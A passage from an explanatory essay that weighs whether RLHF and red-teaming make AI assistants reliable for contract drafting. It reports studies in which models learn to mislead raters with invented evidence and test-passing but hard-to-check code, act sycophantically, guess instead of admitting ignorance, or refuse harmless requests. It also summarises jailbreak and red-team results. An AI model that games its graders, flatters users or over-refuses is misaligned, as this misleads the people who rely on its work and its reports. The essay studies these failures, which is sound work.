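The average concealed changes in both directions, with scores rising on 13 exams and falling on 15. GPT-4 went from 58.3% to 71.7% on the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry exam and from 90.0% to 76.7% on AP microeconomics. The microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so that drop was a difference of four answers. On a set of 1,080 medical questions, which gives a steadier measurement, GPT-4 fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

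OpenAI did not make this comparison for written answers. It said its way of collecting them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions, which would have put the version without RLHF at a disadvantage. The exam results therefore cover knowledge and reasoning but not the kind of work closest to drafting.

The report also credits post-training with making GPT-4 more factual. Its most prominent figure is a gain of 19 percentage points over the latest GPT-3.5, an older model, on OpenAI's internal factuality tests. But that gain reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models, including the text-prediction stage.

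The evidence from TruthfulQA is more direct. Before post-training, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it did much better. OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained questions from the test, which weakens the result somewhat, but InstructGPT improved similarly, so it is reasonable to think that RLHF taught both models to avoid common misconceptions.

Before post-training, GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's plots for the same questions show much poorer calibration afterwards, and the company wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The change in training target may explain this. Text prediction penalises a model for assigning the wrong probabilities to the next token, whereas RLHF rewards it for answers that people prefer, however accurate the probabilities behind them.

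Users can recover some of the lost information by asking the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. RLHF does not always make stated confidence less reliable. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on several tests of Llama3-8B, a small open model. Ordinary RLHF reduced the gap from 20.8 to 17.3 points on a common-sense test but increased it from 86.1 to 88.4 on school mathematics, where the model answered without showing its reasoning. One version with an adjusted reward cut the gap on the common-sense test to 4.6 points with about the same accuracy. Developers can therefore reduce overconfidence by making calibration part of the training target, and the better calibration of recent models on agent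 tests suggests some progress.

### Where the rewards come from now

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and the instructions to raters always leave gaps. OpenAI reported that such gaps could lead to unwanted behaviour, and that its models sometimes refused innocuous requests. It therefore added rewards based on AI feedback when training GPT-4. People wrote a rubric, and a copy of GPT-4 used it to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or forbidden content. Training rewarded refusals of harmful requests and penalised refusals of harmless ones.

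Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, makes wider use of written rules. A model compares answers using a list of principles, and its judgements replace many human ones. This makes the standard more explicit and the judgements much cheaper. However, the principles are general, and the target is still a model's prediction of which answer is better.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, has the same objective as RLHF with a separate reward model, but it adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The RLHF Book describes it as a simpler way to solve the same optimisation problem.

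A bigger change came when developers began rewarding answers that a program can check, because these rewards depend on correctness rather than anyone's opinion. The RLHF Book uses three recipes to show how developers came to combine the methods.

| Model | Demonstrations | Human or AI preferences | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 requests | Reward model trained on about 33,000 requests | None |
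| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million examples, mostly synthetic | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 requests |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | More than 100,000 worked solutions at first, then about 800,000 samples | Reward models in the final stage | Most of the reinforcement learning |

Checkable rewards come closest to measuring reliability. For work that no program can check, developers can have experts describe good work in a rubric and have a model grade against it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well this works on two such tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

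Training on the expert's own scores raised its ratings of the stories by 39 points and of the research plans by 18. This required on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, far more than people could supply. A weaker grader, built from the same model being trained and given the expert's grading instructions, then replaced the expert. Training with this grader achieved only 8% of the possible gain on stories and 39% on plans before the expert's ratings began to fall. After that, further training raised the grader's scores but made the model worse at the task.

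Rubrics based on the expert's comments achieved up to 35% of the possible gain on stories, but on research plans they did no better than the original instructions. Retraining the grader on the expert's full written assessments achieved about 80% of the gain on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of the gain on research plans with 10 times fewer.

A developer training a model to write good contracts will probably need lawyers' judgements throughout training as well as a rubric at the start. The expert in this experiment was itself a language model, and lawyers might be harder to imitate.

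### What developers disclose

Developers of leading assistants say little about how they combine these methods. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names RLHF but omits details of the training method and the data. According to the RLHF Book, models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training, and developers of the most complex models have not released full details. Buyers can learn some of what goes into training from documents like those for GPT-6 Astra, but seldom how much of each component is used.

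Open models give some idea of how much computing reinforcement learning takes. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for R1's reinforcement learning and 2.8 million to train its base model to predict text, so reinforcement learning took about 5% of the total. The RLHF Book reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown since.

People often use "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. This usage spread after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and said it had used RLHF, and it continued after researchers added DPO, AI feedback and checkable rewards. Strictly, RLHF is only one way of training on preferences, and training on preferences is only one part of post-training. The looser usage makes it easy to credit human feedback with gains that came from other methods. If a new model is much better at mathematics,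 for example, checkable rewards are a more likely cause than people's preferences between answers.

### Whether RLHF changes only style

Some critics hold that RLHF changes little except style. The 2023 paper *LIMA* gave a well-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from the text-prediction stage, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. GPT-4's nearly unchanged exam average fits this hypothesis. If it is right, human feedback could make a contract easier to read but would add little to the model's understanding of contract law.

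In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his RLHF Book, Lambert replies that style is "intertwined with what the information is". He compares two answers from the Tülu 3 family to a question about what RLHF is, one from a model trained only on demonstrations and the other from the same model after preference training. The first is four plain paragraphs. The second is longer and uses headings, numbered lists and bold type, though Lambert grants that its information is similar.

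The example supports him somewhat better than that concession suggests. The first answer mentions preferences only in a list of possible kinds of feedback. The second explains the method's central idea, that people compare pairs of actions and the system infers a reward function from their choices. Both models presumably learned this during the text-prediction stage, but only one used it in its answer. A reader who needed the explanation would consider that a difference in substance.

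Lambert also points out that reinforcement learning can teach a model with no other post-training to reason at length and score higher on mathematics and logic tests. This is good evidence against the claim that all post-training is superficial, but much weaker evidence about human feedback, because the rewards in such experiments usually come from checking whether answers are correct. The TruthfulQA results are more relevant to human feedback, since InstructGPT's large gain on that test came when OpenAI trained it on human preferences, after it had been trained on demonstrations.

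Lambert concedes that many developers have taken preference training too far. Their models did very well on automatic tests of conversation but worse at mathematics or coding, and few people used them. The developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, reported in 2023 that DPO had improved human ratings while lowering benchmark scores. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, chose a version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over those that did best on conversation tests.

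Preference training also tends to make answers longer, because people who judge quickly often find longer answers more thorough or trustworthy. This effect is common enough that some conversation tests now correct for length. In a contract, extra text can help if it supplies a missing definition, but each added clause gives a lawyer more to check and might conflict with another.

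## When human approval and correctness come apart

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people approve of, so the first premise depends on how closely approval tracks correctness. Approval and correctness often coincide, as InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA suggest. But if a rater chooses a convincing wrong answer, it enters the training data just as a correct one would. Experiments since 2023 have found several ways that training for approval or good test scores can produce answers that seem better than they are.

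### Errors that raters miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of a model's output with known right answers, before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems that had an average of 34 automatic tests each.

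The researchers trained small open models. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

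They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and all earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
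|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After RLHF, the reading model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the tests the students tried. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not being careless.

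When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment shows that RLHF can make models more misleading when people judge answers under tight time limits, but it used models with about 7 billion parameters and one kind of reward at a time. Developers of current assistants combine many rewards, so the size of the effect in their models could be quite different.

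Rater error can also distort a law firm's own trial, because the firm records any failure its lawyers miss as a success. Suppose an assistant makes a serious error in 10% of drafts and the reviewing lawyers miss 30% of those errors. If they never reject a good draft, the firm records a failure rate of 7%. Suppose a new version makes just as many errors, but they are harder to spot, so the lawyers miss 48% of them. The recorded rate falls to 5.2%, and the firm concludes that the assistant has improved.

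### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

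To find out whether human choices encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of the pairs it had not seen. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

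In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

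These percentages come from a deliberately hard test, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. But the crowd workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. A lawyer who already believes a clause is enforceable may be easier to please with a draft that assumes it is.

### How much preference training contributes

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, although many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, adopted users' opinions, and protected users' self-image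 when giving advice.

After training on demonstrations alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. For OLMo 3, a later stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers had a larger effect. The model sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this later stage, which doesn't use human preferences.

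This weakens the claim that human raters are the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out their influence. Developers often use existing assistants to generate demonstrations, as Tülu 3's developers mostly did. If those assistants had already learned from human preferences, some of the resulting sycophancy could have reached the new model through the demonstrations.

Sycophancy is difficult to measure because agreement can be the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement. The paper first measures how much more often the more agreeable answer in a pair was preferred than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. In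 all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

The differences were larger for some kinds of claim. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The raters a developer chooses, and what it asks them to judge, can therefore determine whether its data encourages sycophancy in a particular area.

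Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that giving models a profile of the user after training increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. They sent 14 models messages that invited such agreement, with and without the profile placed just before the message. The messages were more provocative than most office requests, so the effect in a law firm might be smaller. Still, a firm whose assistant stores information about each lawyer should test the assistant with those profiles switched on.

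### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the new version was too sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

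OpenAI's tests before the release had given little warning. The standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company's pre-release tests did not check for it. OpenAI chose to release the new version on the basis of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

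The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or poor reliability, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to describe known limitations when announcing smaller updates. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected only a subtle change, so a firm that had tested ChatGPT in early April would have had no notice that its results might be out of date.

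OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward. But the case shows a weakness in using approval both to train a model and to check it. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-ups will make a more flattering model look better.

### Why guessing pays

Sometimes the right response is to admit ignorance. If a client's instructions don't say which country's law governs a contract, a good draft leaves a marked blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard grading discourages such admissions.

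Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

More generally, let c be the model's chance of being right and k the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering beats abstaining when

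c − (1 − c) · k > 0, or equivalently c > k / (1 + k)

A tester who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above t can set the penalty for a wrong answer at k = t / (1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 75% |
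| 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating in the question how confident a model should be before it answers, so that it can adjust its caution.

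*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article from OpenAI, shows how much this kind of scoring can hide by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a one-point penalty for each error, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Both would do worse than a program that always replied "I don't know", which would score zero. Testers therefore need to choose a penalty that reflects how much harm a wrong answer does and how useful a correct one is.

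Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, text prediction produces some false statements without any scoring, even when the training text contains no errors. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but a developer that wants to rank highly has a reason not to do this.

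That part of the argument is about developers' incentives, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly leaderboards affect training. Scoring affects training more directly in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where developers often use right-or-wrong scores as the reward. Giving a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still improve its score when the search finds nothing useful.

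### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

An older experiment found a similar shift from missing answers to wrong ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Some had learned only to predict text, and others had learned to follow instructions. The researchers gave them additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and text-handling tasks such as shortening an agenda, wording each kind of task in 15 natural ways. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

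Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, and their results depended less on how questions were worded. But they also gave more wrong answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Avoidance also increased little on harder questions, where a cautious model would decline more often. Even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60% correct in any of the five sets, after allowing for lucky guesses in science.

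The researchers then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' answers. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could see were difficult. These mistakes were rare enough for people to supervise the models safely only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

Whether the later models were less reliable, as the title claims, depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. The later models were correct more often, so they were more reliable if the two are equally bad. If a wrong answer is much worse, they may well have been less reliable. Much of the earlier models' avoidance was text that didn't answer the question, rather than cautious refusal. But a user can see that such a response is useless, and may not notice a plausible wrong date in a contract.

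RLHF can't be the whole explanation, because the BLOOM models followed the same pattern and their developers had trained them on a range of tasks without human comparisons. The study also included no models that used tools or long reasoning, so it is better evidence about the first instruction-trained models than about those of 2026. Later models vary a good deal in how often they decline to answer. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, it found that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The later o4-mini, however, almost never declined.

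### Whether expert raters would help

Developers can hire experts to judge answers, but experts may disagree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 on eight aspects of safety and quality.

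The researchers measured the psychiatrists' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in the ratings come mostly from the answers and close to 0 when they come mostly from the raters. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as the lowest acceptable value, but the psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage, and least about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

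Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. If one expert gives an answer 2 and another gives it 5, a reward model trained on the average learns a score of 3.5, which neither would have given. More raters would make the average steadier but would not settle which approach the assistant should follow.

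Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreement is, and mental health is an unusually hard case. The raters saw isolated answers to invented messages, with no patient history, and no laboratory test could settle who was right. Contract drafting has more objective requirements. Lawyers can agree on whether the notice period matches the client's instructions, even if they disagree about how hard to push for an indemnity. A firm can also write its chosen approach into its checklist, but a developer has to train one assistant for firms that would choose differently.

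### Training models to hold back

If training rewards guessing, developers can change the reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points (between 0 and 1) for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing its changes. An attempt with probability p of success earns p points on average, so it earns more than the fallback only if p is greater than c.

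This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty in another form. If we subtract c from all three rewards and divide by 1 − c, the reward for success is still 1, the reward for the fallback is 0, and the reward for an error is −c / (1 − c).

In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach this behaviour. In one experiment, a program in a maze could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. When the safe square was worth 0.3 or more, the program soon learned to retreat every time. When it was worth 0.1, the program almost stopped retreating. Once the program nearly always made the same choice, it had little experience of the alternatives, and the training updates became too small to change its behaviour.

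Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from never trying. The researchers applied the method to small Qwen3 models and set their level of caution through instructions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting produced an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for training that rewarded only success. The success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

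The model achieved this mainly by declining to answer. The figures imply that it declined at least 73% of the problems and that at most about two-thirds of its answers were right. That is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have to check every answer, but the model is still far too inaccurate to use unsupervised.

Gpt-5-thinking-mini's results on SimpleQA also suggest progress, as do the uneven gains in calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found in newer agents.

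Extending GracefulRL to contracts would be harder because it requires labeling each attempt as a success or an error, and a program can check only part of a contract. If the lawyer or model judge checking the rest overlooked a missing liability cap, the draft would earn the full point, and training would make the assistant more likely to repeat the omission than to ask the client about the cap.

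## What adversarial testing can and cannot show

A reward can discourage only the errors that a grader notices, so developers also use people and programs to search for failures before release. The second premise in the case for trusting an assistant is that this adversarial testing finds and removes the failures users would encounter. It has clearly made assistants harder to misuse, but a law firm can learn much less from it about contract drafts, partly because most testers look for other kinds of failure and partly because finding failures doesn't measure how common they are.

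### Who does the testing

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises by AI developers and others, along with 104 research papers, and found no agreed definition of red-teaming. The testers in the six exercises were experts in fields such as law or national security, crowds recruited online or at events, and other language models.

Experts usually had the most freedom. In two of the exercises, testing before release lasted six or seven months. Crowd testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to subjects where bad answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

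Language models can test on a much larger scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. However, automated testing misses any failure that the classifier can't recognise.

Adversarial training differs from adversarial testing in that the developer trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary quality testing checks whether a product does what it is supposed to do on the requests people normally make. An adversarial tester might try to make a contract assistant reveal another client's terms, while a quality tester might give it fifty typical leases and check how it handles the break clauses.

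### From a finding to a fix

Findings from adversarial testing can become training data, as they did in an early Anthropic project. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices for RLHF, training a reward model to give harmful replies lower scores. They tested the resulting model in other conversations, in which the workers didn't know which version they were attacking.

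The largest model trained this way was considerably harder to attack than the smaller ones, whereas models without such training got no harder to attack as their size increased. The most resistant system generated sixteen replies and showed only the two that the reward model rated least harmful, but it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

A developer can also change something outside the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The American team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It combined them with an attack on the model itself, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

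The British team submitted more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its filters further. The team then tested again, and this cycle continued for several months. Sometimes a new instruction is the quickest fix, as when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to reduce flattery.

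Retesting matters because a model may learn to refuse one wording of an attack and still comply with another. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks it had found in earlier rounds, which checks whether old faults have returned. OpenAI also took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data, to see whether the training had worked more generally.

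Outsiders can seldom check a fix so closely. Feffer and colleagues found that developers often gave few details of their fixes and had no standard way to report improvements, so it was hard to tell whether they had dealt with the problems. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and none led a developer to withhold its model. In 2026, however, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

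### How much harder misuse has become

Several tests compare resistance to attack before and after such work. The figures below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
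| Success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% without filters | 4.4% with filters |
| Refusals of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Resistance to instructions planted in outside content | 96.23% | 99.79% (GPT-6 Astra) |

These are large gains, but all of the systems could still be broken. AISI's two times come from leading systems released six months apart, and its testers broke both. They had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. In 2026 they found another for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that systems were much better defended against biological misuse than against misuse in most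 other subjects, and basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

A low success rate per attack gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If planted instructions succeed 0.21% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is about 88%. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

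Results also depend heavily on who is testing. In a public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic's filters withstood five days of attempts before four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 experienced participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers spent 1,700 hours on a later version without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in Anthropic's paid programme had also failed to find one for an intermediate version, but more expert testers outside the programme succeeded with automated tools and a lot of effort.

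### Finding failures and counting them

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, testers seek out hard or suspicious cases so that developers can diagnose and remove faults. Acceptance testing uses cases that represent real use, to establish whether the system will fail rarely enough. He compares them to driving practice and a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, whereas an examiner follows a set procedure meant to resemble normal driving. The learner's failures during practice therefore can't be used to estimate their accident rate.

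Zhao shows why a count of faults can mislead with data from Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults Adams observed belonged to a class that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Compare removing a hundred of these with removing one fault that causes a failure every five years:

100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 fewer failures a year

1 × 1/5 = 0.2 fewer failures a year

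The single fix does ten times as much good, although the other team can report a hundred. Zhao's example is an illustration, not a measurement, but the same arithmetic applies to assistants. A lawyer drafting a lease is very unlikely to accidentally type a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to devise. If the assistant often keeps the notice period from an old contract, though, lawyers might run into that mistake every week.

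The comparison works less well for security, because attackers look for rare faults on purpose. A developer has good reason to fix a jailbreak that no ordinary user would discover. The fix makes the assistant safer but doesn't noticeably change how often it drafts a bad contract.

The rate at which testers find failures also depends on how they search. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of the first half-million questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the questions to provoke such replies, and the rate rose to over 40%, although the chatbot hadn't changed. The trained model repeatedly exploited one weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. Even the 3.7% is a rate for model-written questions, and the rate for real users could have been higher or lower.

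Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's filters both by searching for failures and by running them on live traffic. People attacking an older version found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, or about 0.019 per thousand. For a redesigned version, they found 2 in 226,000, or about 0.009 per thousand. At the older rate, testers would have expected about four, so finding two could easily be luck. The final version flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That figure estimates how often the filters would interrupt people in ordinary use, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining answers were any good.

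A model can do worse on hard tests without appearing to do worse in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports results from long simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so violations roughly tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulation may have exposed a real weakness that users seldom trigger, or the live trial may have missed some violations. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

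### What testers look for

Contract drafters mostly worry about inoffensive errors, such as a wrong notice period, while red-teamers mostly look for other kinds of failure. Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say offensive or harmful things. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 83 dealt at least partly with output whose harmfulness people may dispute, such as hate speech or violent images. Others covered leaks of private data or help with phishing.

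Some red teams do test innocent requests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. In one case, the team posed as a person in distress and talked with a chatbot. In another, it asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without stating their gender, repeating each prompt 50 times to look for bias. The team thinks harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident, but says most AI safety research assumes an attacker and overlooks accidental failures.

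The Microsoft team also stresses the setting in which people use a model. The same model might help with creative writing in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a mistake could do far more damage. A red team that tests only the model may miss faults in the search, filters or databases around it.

Drafting errors are also harder to recognise. A security specialist could read a contract with no liability cap and see nothing wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge whether an answer contained hate speech but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, so the team brought in experts. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, lists limited collaboration among domain experts, red-teamers and users as an unresolved problem.

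Resistance to attack also doesn't indicate general competence. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much effort the developer had put into the model's defences.

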